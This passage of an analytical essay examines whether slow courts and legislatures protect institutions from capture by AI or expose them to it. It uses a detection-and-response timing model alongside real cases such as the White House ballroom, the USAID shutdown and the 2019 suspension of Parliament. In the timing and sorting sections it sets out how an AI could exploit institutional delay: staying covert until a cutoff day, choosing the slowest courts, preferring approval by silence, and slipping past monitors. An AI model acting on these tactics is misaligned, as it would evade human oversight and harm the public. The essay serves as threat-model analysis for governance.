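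There is less evidence for presidential control through AI. Rozenshtein reports that the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting office in the second Trump administration, used an AI model to sort federal employees' replies to a mass email in 2025. That is a much simpler task than predicting a president's judgment across 400 agencies, but it shows that an administration can use a model in government work without waiting for a new statute.

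### Safeguards that arrive after the system

Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, turns the worry about late safeguards into a mathematical model. In the model, a government uses AI to handle administrative decisions and sets up a review that passes or flags each proposed action to keep those decisions lawful. Later the government loses power, and its successor may be an autocrat who wants to weaken the courts and the opposition while still passing every review.

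The autocrat's officials draft an action, see whether it passes, revise it and try again. Suppose each attempt has some chance, *p*, of passing review and being harmful enough to be useful, and an action that passes has a chance, *q*, of surviving legal challenges long enough to matter. With *M* attempts, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − *pq*)^*M*

If *pq* is 1 percent, an illustrative figure, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 10 percent with ten attempts and about 87 percent with 200. Software that can redraft a regulation in minutes makes 200 attempts much easier. If courts worked quickly enough to halve *q*, the chance of success with 200 attempts would fall to about 63 percent.

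Under the formula, both sides of the argument about slowness can be right. A limit on how many drafts officials may submit protects the institution by keeping *M* low, while a slow court exposes it by raising *q*, because harmful actions stay in force for longer. A reform that slowed everything equally would have both effects, and the model does not determine in general which would be larger.

The danger also grows as a government uses AI more widely. There are more offices in which to search for a weakness, and Peterson argues that reviewers will have to standardize their criteria because they can't look closely at every borderline case. A trick that works in one office is then more likely to work in another. In the simplest version of the model, this part of the exposure is proportional to the scale of use multiplied by the degree of standardization. If both double, it quadruples, so safeguards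 have to become four times as effective to keep it from growing.

Standardization is useful at first because clear rules and records make open lawbreaking easier to catch. But once they have deterred most obvious abuse, further standardization mostly helps insiders learn what will pass. Peterson distinguishes records that help outsiders check a decision from uniform criteria that help insiders predict it, and does not conclude that governments should keep worse records.

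Timing makes this worse because officials see the benefits of automation quickly, while safeguards take longer and often need a new statute, independent staff and their own budget. A budget crisis might push a government to expand its AI systems past the point where abuse becomes likely. A later democratic government might repair only part of the damage, because rebuilding a system gets more expensive as more offices rely on it.

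This is one of the more complete accounts of how slow safeguards could lead to a loss of control. But the argument is theoretical, and Peterson can only suggest what evidence would support it, such as a temporary crisis after which automated procedures are never fully rolled back. In his account, a human government exploits the system, and it already holds office and can submit drafts. An AI could do the same only if someone gave it that access or it were already doing the drafting.

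### How long courts and legislatures would have

It would help to know how much time institutions would have to respond. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) studies how a small group could use AI to seize a country. Many of its scenarios involve physical force, through automated weapons or hacked military systems, but it also discusses a company that becomes dominant by having much better AI than anyone else.

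In a note on how governments might stop such a company, they observe that complex antitrust lawsuits often take many years and new legislation can take years too. Some countries, including the United States, allow a monopoly that has not behaved anticompetitively. The company's head could also hide its size in subsidiaries and use its influence to delay a response, because blocking political action is often much easier than starting it.

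So the response takes years, while Davidson and colleagues expect that a single AI project could eventually contribute more intellectual work to military research in months than the rest of the world does in a decade. Their comparison assumes AI far beyond what existed when they wrote. It gives only a rough idea of how far behind an institution could fall, and can't be used to estimate how many months a court or legislature would have to respond.

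Their scenarios also suggest that time may not be the main problem. In one, a popular president announces that AI systems across the executive branch will put presidential directives first, with minimal checks on their legality. The press objects and officials resign. The courts consider the plan and, under pressure from the president, allow it. The judges had time to act, and a faster procedure would only have led to the same decision sooner.

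Davidson described two kinds of coup to Filan in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. In an executive coup, a head of state removes checks on their power one after another, often openly and with legal arguments for each step. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-twentieth century and was widely considered authoritarian by 2020. A process that takes years gives even slow courts time to respond, if judges see where it is leading and are still independent.

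A military coup is much faster, and depends on what people believe. Davidson draws on the political scientist Naunihal Singh, who argues that plotters have to convince the armed forces that the coup has already succeeded. They take over a radio station and announce that they have won. If nobody contradicts them, each officer assumes that the others have accepted the coup and goes along too, even if most of them preferred the old government.

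Something similar could happen without soldiers. Suppose a ministry receives instructions that appear to have the support of every other ministry. If a court needs three years to rule them unlawful, the officials have to decide for themselves, and may take the court's silence as approval. The instructions could then take hold while they were still easy to reverse, because the people who could reverse them thought it was too late.

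### From late regulation to capture

Even if institutions regulate AI late, it does not follow that AI could capture them. A captured institution makes decisions for somebody else, which is different from failing to decide something. A city might take ten years to regulate electric scooters, and the scooter companies might make a lot of money in that time without gaining any control over the city council.

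Delay could lead to capture if a company used profits it earned while unregulated to win over legislators. It could also lead to capture if an agency came to depend so heavily on an AI system that it could no longer reject the system's advice, or if a legislature handed its power to an executive whom the AI, or the people directing it, could control more easily.

None of these steps is automatic. Other rich companies may lobby on the opposite side. An agency that can't do without its software has a serious problem, but it isn't captured unless the software, or someone who controls it, can steer its decisions. An executive with new powers might use them against AI companies. Anyone who argues that slow regulation leads to capture therefore needs evidence for the step in between, not just evidence that laws take years.

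The authors differ in how much of this path they cover. On the pace of lawmaking, Bengio and colleagues worry about policies that come late or miss their target, and don't claim that this amounts to capture. MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss an AI takeover, but base it mainly on AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests and that become able to outsmart people. They also mention that people might gradually and voluntarily hand over influence to more competent AI systems. Rozenshtein and Peterson explain how a president or a new government, rather than an AI system, could gain control of a state's decisions.

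Slow lawmaking might even make capture less attractive. If a legislature takes three years to restrict an AI company, it may also take three years to grant the company a special privilege. A company seeking such a privilege would have little reason to capture an agency with no authority over AI, but much more reason to capture a powerful new licensing body. This helps little if the company already has everything it needs under existing law, because it would then want the legislature to do nothing.

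### The costs of a faster response

Speeding up institutions, the obvious remedy, can also lead to mistakes. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis negotiations, later wrote that if the group had needed to decide within 24 hours, it would have chosen a quite different and much riskier course. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote him to show the danger of having too little time to decide. His remark is just as good an argument for keeping slow procedures wherever events allow.

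Automation can repeat a small error many times. In the attack on the electrical grid, the military AI's confidence in its judgment was 99.7 percent. If that figure were accurate and the system counterattacked in 1,000 such cases, about three counterattacks would hit a country that had not been preparing to attack. A person reviewing each case might catch some of those errors, but probably not with only three minutes to decide.

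Speed also helps officials who want to abuse their power. Locke admitted that good rulers could endanger liberty, because people let them use wide discretion, which worse successors then claimed as a right. Rozenshtein suggests that the friction of a large bureaucracy, with its independent professionals and dissenting experts, may help prevent tyranny. Peterson's examples of this friction include whistleblowers, leaks and subordinates who refuse to cooperate, though none of them is reliable.

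Machiavelli supported a fast office only under strict conditions. The dictator served for a limited time, dealt only with the emergency at hand, and could not abolish the Senate or rewrite the constitution. Machiavelli thought the dictatorship had done Rome good, and blamed the fall of the republic on commands that lasted too long. These limits would also restrict what an AI could do with such an office if it won over the person who held it.

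## The view that it depends on what the AI needs from the institution

A third view accepts both positions, holding that slowness hinders an AI that needs the institution to act, by passing a law, granting a license or entering a judgment, but helps one that only needs the institution not to stop it. The best examples of slowness protecting an institution involve someone who wants a decision from it, such as a corrupt senate that has to get its laws through a second chamber. The best examples of slowness exposing one involve people who went ahead without a decision, such as the developer who demolished a protected house before Monday's hearing.

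Suppose a planning office takes eight months over everything it does, and an AI agent manages construction for a company that wants a new data center. The company has to wait eight months if it can't get financing without a permit. But if it can start pouring concrete without one, it can build for the same eight months before the office orders it to stop.

The side that slowness favors doesn't always win. An office that needs eight months to act can still stop a building that takes three years to construct. Security engineers have a simple test for comparing the two speeds.

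### The timing test

The security writer Winn Schwartau calls the approach time-based security and explains it with a jewelry store. The window breaks at the first blow, so it gives no protection. The alarm goes off within a second and the police take two minutes to arrive, which leaves the robbers 121 seconds. If the glass could hold them up for longer than that, the police would get there first. In symbols, the store is secure if

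P > D + R

where P is the time the protection holds, D is the time it takes to detect the attack, and R is the time it takes to respond. For an institution, P is the time from the start of an action to its point of no return. D is the time until somebody who might object notices the action, and R is the further time until an authority has actually stopped it.

Nobody can say how long a computer network's defenses would hold, so Schwartau sets the protection time, P, to zero and asks how much damage an intruder could do during the time needed for detection and reaction, D + R. In one example, software detects the intruder in 10 seconds, but alerting the staff, getting one of them to a keyboard and fixing the problem take another nine minutes. Instant detection would shorten the exposure by less than 2 percent. Schwartau adds that alerting the staff can take as long as 64 hours, the length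 of a weekend.

People who guard buildings use a stricter standard. Sandia National Laboratories' *Physical Protection 101* (2008), a course on securing biological laboratories, counts delay as protection only if it comes after detection, and counts an alarm as detection only once someone has checked it. By that standard, if an agency drafts a rule in private for 300 days and then takes public comments for 100 days, outsiders have 100 days of protection. They have less if nobody works out what the text means until the second month of the comment period.

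The same principle applies at nuclear plants, where guards must detect intruders early enough to reach them before they finish. According to *Assessment of Physical Security Modeling and Simulation in the Vulnerability Assessment Process* (Byrum, Pickrell and colleagues, 2025), the whole protection system is ineffective without such timely detection. The guards must also defeat the intruders once they reach them, so Byrum and colleagues multiply the chance of interruption by the chance that the guards then win. If the opponents of a captured rule had a 90 percent chance of reaching a judge in time, and the judge had a 50 percent chance of siding with them, the protection would work 45 percent of the time.

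### Two invented cases

The numbers in these two cases are invented. In the first, an AI persuades an agency to propose a rule that favors the AI's owner. The agency takes 400 days to adopt the rule, outsiders notice the problem after 60 days, and a court or legislature needs another 200 to stop it. In the second, an AI moves a company's assets to a country where the courts can't recover them. The move is final after 30 days, somebody notices after 10, and a court can stop it in another 14.

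| Case | Days to point of no return | Days to notice | Days to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule change | 400 | 60 | 200 | Stopped with 140 days to spare |
| Rule change, all procedure takes half as long | 200 | 60 | 100 | Stopped with 40 days to spare |
| Rule change, all procedure takes 30 percent as long | 120 | 60 | 60 | No time to spare |
| Rule change, only adoption gets faster | 250 | 60 | 200 | Too late by 10 days |
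| Private action | 30 | 10 | 14 | Stopped with 6 days to spare |
| Private action, response takes twice as long | 30 | 10 | 28 | Too late by 8 days |

In the first case, procedure could run up to three times faster and still protect the institution, provided that whoever has to stop a bad rule speeds up as much as the agency that adopts it. If only adoption speeds up, the protection fails once adoption takes less than 260 days, a cut of just over a third. A government that speeds up rulemaking but not its courts therefore takes a bigger risk than one that speeds up both.

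If outsiders needed 20 days to notice instead of 60, both procedures could shrink to 10 percent of their original length before the protection failed.

In the private action, the court's slowness delays the response but not the AI. If the AI could move the assets in an hour, no realistic court would be fast enough, so a safeguard already in place, such as a waiting period, would have to delay the transfer.

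Slowing every procedure equally can even backfire. Suppose a minister can issue an order in 50 days and a court takes 100 to suspend it. Even if both start on the same day, the suspension comes 50 days after the order. If every procedure takes twice as long, that gap grows to 100 days. Slowing everything equally protects an institution only where stopping a decision takes less time than making it.

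Real delays also vary from case to case, and an attacker can choose among them. Byrum and colleagues advise against averaging a plant's results over different kinds of attack, because intruders will pick the kind that suits them. Similarly, an average court response time of two weeks is not very reassuring if one court takes six, because an AI that can choose where to act may well choose that court's district.

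The software also lets analysts set the point at which intruders switch from avoiding detection to working quickly. For the rule change, that point would be day 200, because opponents who noticed any later would have too little time to respond. For the private action, it would be day 16. In either case, an AI could work secretly until that day and finish the rest openly.

### Slow procedure defends whatever is in place

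Slow procedure protects any status quo, including one that an AI created. Once the agency in the example has adopted the rule, the AI's owner has what it wanted, and its opponents are the ones who need the agency to act. If repeal takes another 400 days, the same procedure that held the AI back for over a year will protect its gains for at least as long.

American presidents have long used this advantage. Moe and Howell (1999), in *Unilateral Action and Presidential Power*, argue that a president can change policy by executive order, quickly and without warning, so that Congress and the courts can only respond after the change is made. If they can't respond effectively, the president wins by default. Even if they do respond, it could take years, and the president may still get much of what he or she wanted.

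Their model also shows how far a president can go. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a policy stands at 1 on a scale from 0 to 10. The middle member of Congress prefers 4, the president prefers 9, and the member whose vote decides whether Congress can override a veto prefers 6. Ordinarily, Congress passes a law that sets the policy at 4, and the president signs it because 4 is better than 1. A president who can act alone sets the policy at 6 instead. Congress would like to bring it back to 4, but the president vetoes the bill, and the member who prefers 6 has no reason to override.

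Going further would be a mistake, because if the president chose 7, the member at 6 would support any policy between 5 and 7, and Congress could override a veto and bring the policy back almost to 5. A moderate unilateral change can therefore last longer than an extreme one. An AI acting through a president, or through anyone else who can move first, would do best to limit the change to what just enough people will accept. Moe and Howell offered this as a theory and were still collecting data to test it when they published.

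A legislature that does nothing may not preserve the present policy. *Why doesn´t Congress preempt the president´s unilateral policies?* points out that if the president acts second, members of Congress should expect the policy to change whether or not they pass a law. Lawmakers who put off a decision about AI agents are in a similar position if companies keep deploying more of them, because the status quo they meant to preserve will have changed by the time they vote.

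Safeguards adopted early get the same protection. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that even where AI changes faster than institutions can respond, existing restrictions may already cover the new behavior. A law against unauthorized bank transfers doesn't need an amendment each time someone invents a new way to make them. An AI that wanted the law repealed would have to go through the legislature, which is slow.

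### Sorting what an AI might do

*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a hypothetical startup whose founder hands the work to AI agents and doesn't supervise them. One agent collects market data from websites, perhaps against their terms of service. Another searches patent databases for ideas and may infringe somebody's rights. A third writes growth forecasts for investors that could amount to fraud. The agents can do all of this without asking an official for anything.

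The law may also be useful to the same agents. They might buy data under a contract, license a patent, or sue a supplier that takes their money and delivers nothing. The table sorts some of Kolt's examples and a few others.

| What the AI does | What it needs from the institution | Effect of slowness |
|---|---|---|
| Copies data against a website's terms | No one stops it | Helps the AI |
| Misleads investors with its forecasts | No one stops it | Helps the AI |
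| Moves money or deletes records overnight | No one stops it | Helps the AI |
| Sues a supplier for a refund | A judgment | Holds the AI back |
| Tries to stop a leak of its trade secrets | A quick court order | Holds the AI back |
| Seeks a license for a new business | An approval | Holds the AI back |
| Keeps a license it already has | No one revokes it | Helps the AI |

Many cases are mixed. Kolt suggests that an AI with influence over the rules that bind it might write more lenient cryptocurrency regulations or enforce the existing ones less strictly. The two could have much the same effect, but new regulations usually have to go through notice and comment, while lax enforcement only requires officials to leave violations alone. An AI facing a slow rulemaking process would have good reason to try to weaken enforcement first.

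An AI can sign a contract in seconds without a court, but the contract is worth more if both sides expect a court to enforce it. In a private dispute, delay tends to favor whoever already holds the money or the goods. Slow courts therefore hurt an AI that has paid for data it hasn't received, but help one that has received the data and hasn't paid.

An AI agent can copy a database at night without help, but it needs people to use a court. As Kolt notes, AI agents lack legal personhood and *standing*, which requires that whoever sues has suffered an injury of their own that the court can remedy. Kolt suggests that they could hire humans to help, and several websites already offer this service. Agreeing to file the papers wouldn't give a hired stranger standing, so the plaintiff would more likely be the startup, which signed the contract.

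Drafting laws is harder to classify. Kolt reports that a city government in Brazil used AI to draft legislation in 2023, and that the United Arab Emirates has indicated it plans to do so nationally. A law needs a vote, so slowness should delay it. But if the legislature has already decided to pass a law on the subject and asked an AI to write it, the AI can add a clause that may pass because nobody reads it closely.

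In a milder example from outside government, Anthropic credits several of its Claude models as contributors to the document that guides Claude's behavior. Kolt observes that the company invited the models to take part and that they didn't scheme to get the role.

The wording of a statute can also determine whether delay blocks an applicant or lets it through. Suppose an agency has 90 days to decide whether to give a company a license. If the statute treats silence as a refusal, an overworked agency blocks the company, but if it treats silence as consent, the same agency lets the company through without looking at the application. An AI that could choose between the two procedures would prefer the one that treats silence as consent, especially if it could also keep the agency busy.

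Larger plans usually contain both kinds of step. A company might need a license to open an AI-run bank, and then need only to be left alone while it signs up half the country. Slowness protects people here if the company must get the license before its expansion becomes irreversible. Luuk's simulated gates worked because the agent couldn't finish without passing them. If the company can sign up customers first and apply afterwards, the wait for the license gives it more time to grow.

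### Reversibility, visibility and response speed

Three factual questions remain after an action is sorted: whether anyone can undo it (P in the timing test), how soon somebody notices it (D), and how fast an authority can stop it (R). People often disagree about slow procedure because they assume different answers.

If a court can fully reverse an action ten years later, the delay does only temporary harm. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) uses reversibility to decide how much freedom to give AI in computer security. An AI may act without approval if the organization can undo the action within a time it can tolerate. For example, the AI might slow down a burst of suspicious login attempts and leave people to review the decision later. Any other action needs approval first, even if waiting means the AI can't act in time.

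*Regulating AI Agents* (2026), however, warns that emergency shutdowns and rollbacks might not work on AI agents, and that some consequential actions may be impossible to reverse. In a government, the person who wants to restore the old situation may also lack the authority to order it, which is usually not a problem for a software team.

Visibility depends partly on the kind of action. A proposed regulation has a publication date, while a private transaction may leave only a line in a company's records. Kolt warns that very capable agents might avoid open violations and commit ones that people can't readily detect. Many agents could also make decisions that are harmless individually but destructive together. The timing test fits such cumulative harm badly, since it assumes a single action with a start date. If nothing that happens on any one day seems worth objecting to, D could be longer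 than the whole process.

The response can be slow even when detection works perfectly. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies track how long their staff take to review a warning about an AI agent and fix the problem. Until someone steps in, the agent can keep working at machine speed. Monitoring software that can block an agent generally stops only individual actions, so the agent keeps looking for a way around it. Longer reviews during a surge of warnings may mean that the staff are overwhelmed, and the paper suggests that governments treat this slowdown as a sign that governments might need to intervene.

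A response also requires someone with the power to make it. At most AI laboratories, outsiders can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026). For these outsiders, R includes the time it takes to pass a law giving somebody the power to act. A judge who can apply an existing statute may need only days to issue a temporary order, while a new law often takes more than a year.

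## Whether later rulings can undo what was done fast

In several recent cases, a government or company acted quickly and judges ruled on the action months or years later. How much the judges could still undo depended largely on whether the action had altered a building, a workforce, an industry or only a legal status.

### The White House ballroom

Workers demolished the East Wing of the White House over three days in October 2025, according to JURIST's *Appeals court blocks White House ballroom, says only Congress can authorize it* (2026). A privately funded ballroom above an underground military installation was to replace it. The National Trust for Historic Preservation, a nonprofit that Congress created to look after historic places, sued in December. By then no court order could save the East Wing, so the dispute was about the ballroom.

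In *National Trust for Historic Preservation v. National Park Service* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia denied the Trust's first request for an injunction in February. According to Yoder's summary of the case, the Trust then added a claim that the project needed express approval from Congress. It requested an injunction again on March 5, and Judge Richard Leon granted it on March 31. His order barred most further work above ground but allowed work on the military installation to continue.

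The order did not stop the builders, because judges kept suspending it. Leon did so first, and on April 11 the D.C. Circuit's *National Trust for Historic Preservation v. National Park Service* (2026) extended the pause to April 17. The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Park Service v. National Trust for Historic Preservation* (2026) gives the later dates. On April 17 the appeals court suspended the injunction during the appeal. It upheld the injunction on August 7, a little over four months after Leon issued it, but gave the government two more weeks. On the day those ran out, Chief Justice John Roberts issued another pause, according to the Supreme Court's docket. On August 31 the full Court voted five to four to suspend the injunction until it has dealt with the government's planned appeal.

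A stay normally keeps things as they are while judges decide a case, but here each stay suspended an order to stop construction, so the building kept growing. In *Reply in Support of Application for Stay*, Sauer (2026), who represents the government as Solicitor General, told the Supreme Court in August that the project was 65 percent complete. In January an official had told the trial court that the foundations could still take modest changes to the building's height and width. By August, Sauer argued, no major change was feasible, and stopping would leave an unstable 70-foot structure on the White House grounds. When the Trust blamed the government for building illegally, Sauer replied that four months of stays had brought the project to this point.

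The majority accepted much of this. In weighing the harms of an injunction, it cited the national security reasons officials had given and the difficulty of securing a half-finished building, so work done while the courts were deciding became a reason to let the rest go ahead.

The majority's main reason, however, concerned standing to sue rather than timing. The Trust relied on one member, Alison Hoagland, who expected to dislike the sight of the ballroom on her roughly monthly visits to the neighborhood. The majority thought such distaste probably does not give anyone standing, and said it did "not pass upon the legality" of the project. Roberts, dissenting with three other justices, thought the construction was probably unlawful. A statute forbids new buildings on federal parkland in the capital without express authority from Congress, and all Congress had voted that year was about $2.5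 million for maintaining the president's residence.

If the Supreme Court had ruled in April, it would presumably have turned away the same plaintiff. The delay still mattered, because opponents could then have looked for a plaintiff with a more concrete injury, or gone to Congress, when much less of the building had been built.

The Trust accused the administration of trying to "outrun judicial review". The law professor Aziz Huq sees the same thing in the administration's immediate cuts to grants, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump's 'lightning speed' outpaces the courts*. The recipients depended on the money, so even a temporary loss discouraged them from suing. The White House spokesperson Davis Ingle called speed a virtue and said there was no time to waste. Sauer replied to the Trust's accusation that the executive was racing to outrun threats to the president's life, that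 the government had been candid about its pace all along, and that the lower courts had let the work continue. He has a point about the courts, which could have refused the stays. But their decision to let work continue doesn't show that the project was lawful, and no justice said it was.

The law professor Samuel Bray defends the limits on what courts can decide. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that judges can give rulings that people obey even in the bitterest disputes, and that this power comes with restraints. Judges can't decide a dispute that nobody has brought, or one where the plaintiff has no real stake. In his view, their legitimacy depends in the long run on keeping to those limits "come what may". If Bray is right, courts will leave some fast and unlawful acts unreviewed, and it will be up to Congress and the voters to deal with them.

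When the appeals court heard the case in June, Judge Patricia Millett asked whether the courts would be powerless if the government moved very quickly to bulldoze the Statue of Liberty. The government's lawyer answered, "I think that's right, yes." Sauer later took a softer line, writing that someone who ran a boat service there would have standing. To stop the demolition, that person would still have to get before a judge before it was finished.

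Sauer had asked for the opposite pace three years earlier. As Trump's personal lawyer in the prosecution over the 2020 election, he urged the Supreme Court not to decide "at breakneck speed" whether former presidents are immune. The Court ruled in July 2024, too late for a trial before that year's election. After Trump won, the Justice Department dropped the charges. Slowness served Trump in both cases, by helping him avoid a trial as a defendant and an injunction as president.

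The lawsuit was still pending in November 2026, but no injunction was in force. Workers raised the last piece of steel on November 4, the day after Democrats won control of Congress in the midterm elections. The new Congress can hold hearings and demand documents, but the president could veto any law against the project, as Gibbs (2026) points out in *Trump's ballroom could face even more pressure*. A bill to regulate the project's private funding had been in a Senate committee for almost a year. The government has asked the Supreme Court to make its August order permanent without further litigation, according to Law360's *Trump Asks High Court To Make Ballroom Decision Permanent*. Even a complete victory for the National Trust for Historic Preservation might now change little. The Trust's *Statement About Today's Supreme Court Filing* reports that the administration says it is using the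 concrete that goes into nuclear power plants and that nobody could remove the ballroom even if a court ordered it.

### USAID and other agencies

An agency should be easier to restore than a building, since its staff can return. In 2025 the Trump administration shut down the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most of the country's foreign aid, and judges intervened several times while it was happening.

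The court opinion in *J. Does 1-26 v. Elon Musk*, available on FindLaw, describes what happened at USAID almost day by day. Around Monday, January 27, a team arrived from the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office Trump had put Elon Musk in charge of. During that week it obtained "root access", the highest level of control over USAID's computers, and could read, send and delete email from every employee's account. The agency's website went down on Saturday. By Sunday 2,000 email accounts no longer worked, and shortly after midnight on Monday a team member emailed all staff that headquarters would be closed that day. Later that day, Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote to the congressional committees in charge of foreign aid to announce an "intent to initiate consultations".

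By February 7, USAID had put 2,140 of its 4,765 directly hired staff on leave. Another 2,104 were due to follow at 11:59 that night, which would have left about a tenth at work. Hours before that deadline, and within two weeks of the team's arrival, a federal judge in Washington ordered the agency to reinstate those already on leave and not to add any more.

The protection lasted two weeks. On February 21 the same judge declined to extend it, and within days the administration put nearly all the remaining staff on leave. On March 18 another judge, Theodore Chuang in Maryland, ruled that the shutdown had probably violated the Constitution. He ordered Musk's office to restore employees' access to their email and payment systems and to stop dismantling the agency. An appeals court suspended that order ten days later, and on July 1 the State Department took over what was left. Despite Chuang's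 ruling, the employees did not get a working agency back.

Courts did better at restoring money. The Supreme Court, by five votes to four, let stand an order that the government pay aid groups for work they had already done. *The D.C. Circuit Has Quietly Set the Rules for Dismantling Government* (Anderson, 2025) describes the same split between money and staff at the agency that runs Voice of America and funds several regional broadcasters. Trump ordered cuts there on March 14, 2025. In late April, Judge Royce Lamberth told the government to take back staff, restore the broadcasters' grants and resume programming. On May 1 an appeals panel voted two to one to suspend the parts about staff and grants. The full appeals court soon revived the part about grants but not staff, and in the meantime the administration fired 600 contractors.

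One reason for the difference is that federal employees generally have to take complaints about dismissal to a specialized board, which can't readily issue a quick order. Another is that the broadcasters could show that waiting would ruin them. The full court noted that without their monthly payments they would probably not recover even if they eventually won. A later order to pay does little for an organization that has already closed.

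Judges acted in time at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. An appeals panel allowed the bureau to dismiss employees it judged unnecessary after assessing each one. Within days, the administration sent notices to the vast majority of the staff. Judge Amy Berman Jackson halted the dismissals while she looked into whether anyone had done the assessments, and the panel then withdrew its permission. When Anderson was writing in June 2025, the appeal was still undecided, but most of the staff had not yet lost their jobs because of the notices. Agencies also reversed some dismissals without a court order, because they wanted the staff back. The Energy Department had to call back people who safeguard nuclear weapons, and the Agriculture Department had to call back people who were fighting bird flu.

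People made these decisions, though much of the first weekend's work at USAID was done through computer permissions. An AI agent with root access could deactivate 2,000 accounts and take down a website in minutes. It would still need people to lock the building and someone with authority to approve putting staff on leave.

### AI companies and copyright

Companies that build AI language models have trained them on huge amounts of copyrighted text without first getting a ruling that this was lawful. Wilf-Townsend argues that the courts' delay has made the companies more likely to win, because it gave them time to build up *reliance interests*. These are the investments and arrangements that people make on the assumption that a practice is lawful, and they make judges reluctant to end it.

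Wilf-Townsend calculates that the money Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend on AI facilities in 2026 would rank 25th among the world's national economies, between Sweden and Argentina. In the first three months of that year, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to nearly $20 billion. Over the same months, the docket in the New York Times's suit against OpenAI grew from entry 1,082, a letter about Microsoft's records, to entry 1,266, a letter about an expert's deposition.

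Judges could rule for the AI companies without ignoring the law, because it is a close question whether training counts as *fair use*, the kind of copying that US copyright law allows without permission. Wilf-Townsend thinks that few judges will choose to cripple a major industry, and that the Supreme Court will avoid the subject for as long as it can. He tends to hope that the companies win on fair use, so he isn't arguing this because he wants them to lose.

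He was writing in May 2026, and the main question was still open that autumn. The Rio Times's *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that two California judges found fair use for AI companies in June 2025, though one of them said such copying will often be illegal. In July 2026 a court gave final approval to a settlement in which Anthropic pays $1.5 billion over pirated books. On September 29 an appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used the case summaries in Westlaw, a legal database, to train a competing search tool, but the judges distinguished that tool from generative AI. The Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026) reports that the combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November.

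This record fits the argument about reliance but doesn't prove it. A judge who finds fair use may think the law allows it, and the opinion usually won't show whether the money at stake influenced the decision. ROSS's loss isn't a counterexample, because the company had closed in early 2021 and nobody's investment depended on the result. Delay can also destroy the party that moved first. Westlaw's owner sued ROSS in 2020, and ROSS said when it closed that the lawsuit had kept it from raising money. The appeals court ruled more than five years after the closure. Wilf-Townsend makes a related point about health care, where companies may avoid AI tools altogether until they know who is liable for mistakes.

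Money can compensate authors years later, but it may not discourage the next company. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors equals less than a month of its revenue at the early 2026 rate.

### The suspension of Parliament in 2019

On August 28, 2019, the Queen ordered the suspension, or prorogation, of the British Parliament on the advice of Prime Minister Boris Johnson. It was to begin in the second week of September and last until October 14, about two weeks before the United Kingdom was due to leave the European Union. On September 24, in *R (Miller) v The Prime Minister* (2019), all eleven judges who heard the case in the UK Supreme Court ruled that the suspension was unlawful and void, so in law Parliament had never been suspended. Both houses met the next day.

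A ruling could shorten the suspension of Parliament only if it came before October 14, when Parliament would have come back anyway, 47 days after the order. The order was public on the day the Queen made it, and the ruling that stopped it came 27 days later, with 20 days to spare. It came that quickly partly because a group of members of Parliament had gone to court in Scotland at the end of July, before there was any order to challenge.

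Reversal was also unusually simple. Members still held their seats and their staff still had jobs, so once the judges had declared the order void, the Speaker of the House of Commons needed only to call members back. The government accepted the ruling, which undid the closure so completely that a bill given royal assent at the closing ceremony had to receive it again in October.

The ruling could not give back the two weeks in which ministers faced no questions in Parliament. In the days before the suspension began, members had already passed a law requiring the prime minister to seek a delay to Brexit. They could not have done this if the order had taken effect at once.

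The case might easily have gone the other way. The High Court in London had held that the length of a suspension was a political matter, not one for judges to decide, a concern similar to Bray's. If the Supreme Court had agreed, its speed would have made no difference.

### What a court can give back

These cases suggest a rough order, from changes a ruling can reverse almost completely to those it can't reverse at all. The last column gives an action of the same kind that an AI might take or cause.

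| What has changed | What a later ruling can restore | Case | Similar action by an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Nearly everything except the lost time | Suspension of Parliament | Getting an unlawful rule adopted |
| Appointments | The job, if the person still wants it | USAID staff on leave | Getting a hostile official dismissed |
| Money | The sum, if someone can pay it and the recipient still exists | Grants to broadcasters | Moving funds out of an account |
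| A practice many people rely on | Little, if ending it would do wide damage | Training on copyrighted text | Running an agency's daily decisions |
| An experienced workforce | Some of the people, but probably not the organization | USAID after it closed | Taking over the work of a whole office |
| Secrecy | Nothing, though a court can forbid further use | Access to USAID's email | Copying confidential records |
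| A building | A replica at best | The East Wing | Hiring a demolition crew |

Most of what an AI agent could do at machine speed is digital, and some digital acts are easy to undo while others can't be undone. An agency can restore deleted records within hours if it keeps a backup that the agent can't reach. A bank can often reverse a transfer between known accounts, and a stock exchange can cancel some mistaken trades, but money that has gone through several anonymous accounts may be out of any court's reach. Data theft is even harder to undo, because a judge can punish whoever uses the copied files but can't make the copies disappear.

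Capture has to last, which should give slow courts time to act, but an AI that gained control through an unlawful order might keep that control after a judge struck the order down. Suppose a benefits agency breaks the purchasing rules to hand its decisions to an AI system and lets go the 300 people who used to make them. Three years later, a court declares the contract void. The agency is legally free to decide claims by itself again, but it has hardly anyone who knows how, and thousands of people are waiting for their payments. Its lawyers would probably ask the judge for time to comply, and the system would go on deciding claims in the meantime. If the agency had followed the purchasing rules, the court could not have voided the contract for breaking them.

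## Whether gradual capture by legal means is noticed and reversed

The suspension of Britain's Parliament was a single act, so its opponents knew what to challenge. A more patient attacker could change an institution through many small, lawful steps over ten years. If slow procedure protects institutions, it ought to work well here, because most of the steps would go through a legislature and opponents would have years to object. Elected governments have tried this often enough to test whether it does.

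### How elected governments weaken the checks on themselves

In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), the political scientist Nancy Bermeo observed that coups had become rarer and that democracies now tended to erode from within. She described executive aggrandizement, which is close to Davidson's executive coup. A leader removes checks one at a time, usually with the approval of a legislature, a court or a referendum. Everybody notices a military coup, but this gradual process is difficult to oppose because it may never produce a single outrage that brings people out to protest.

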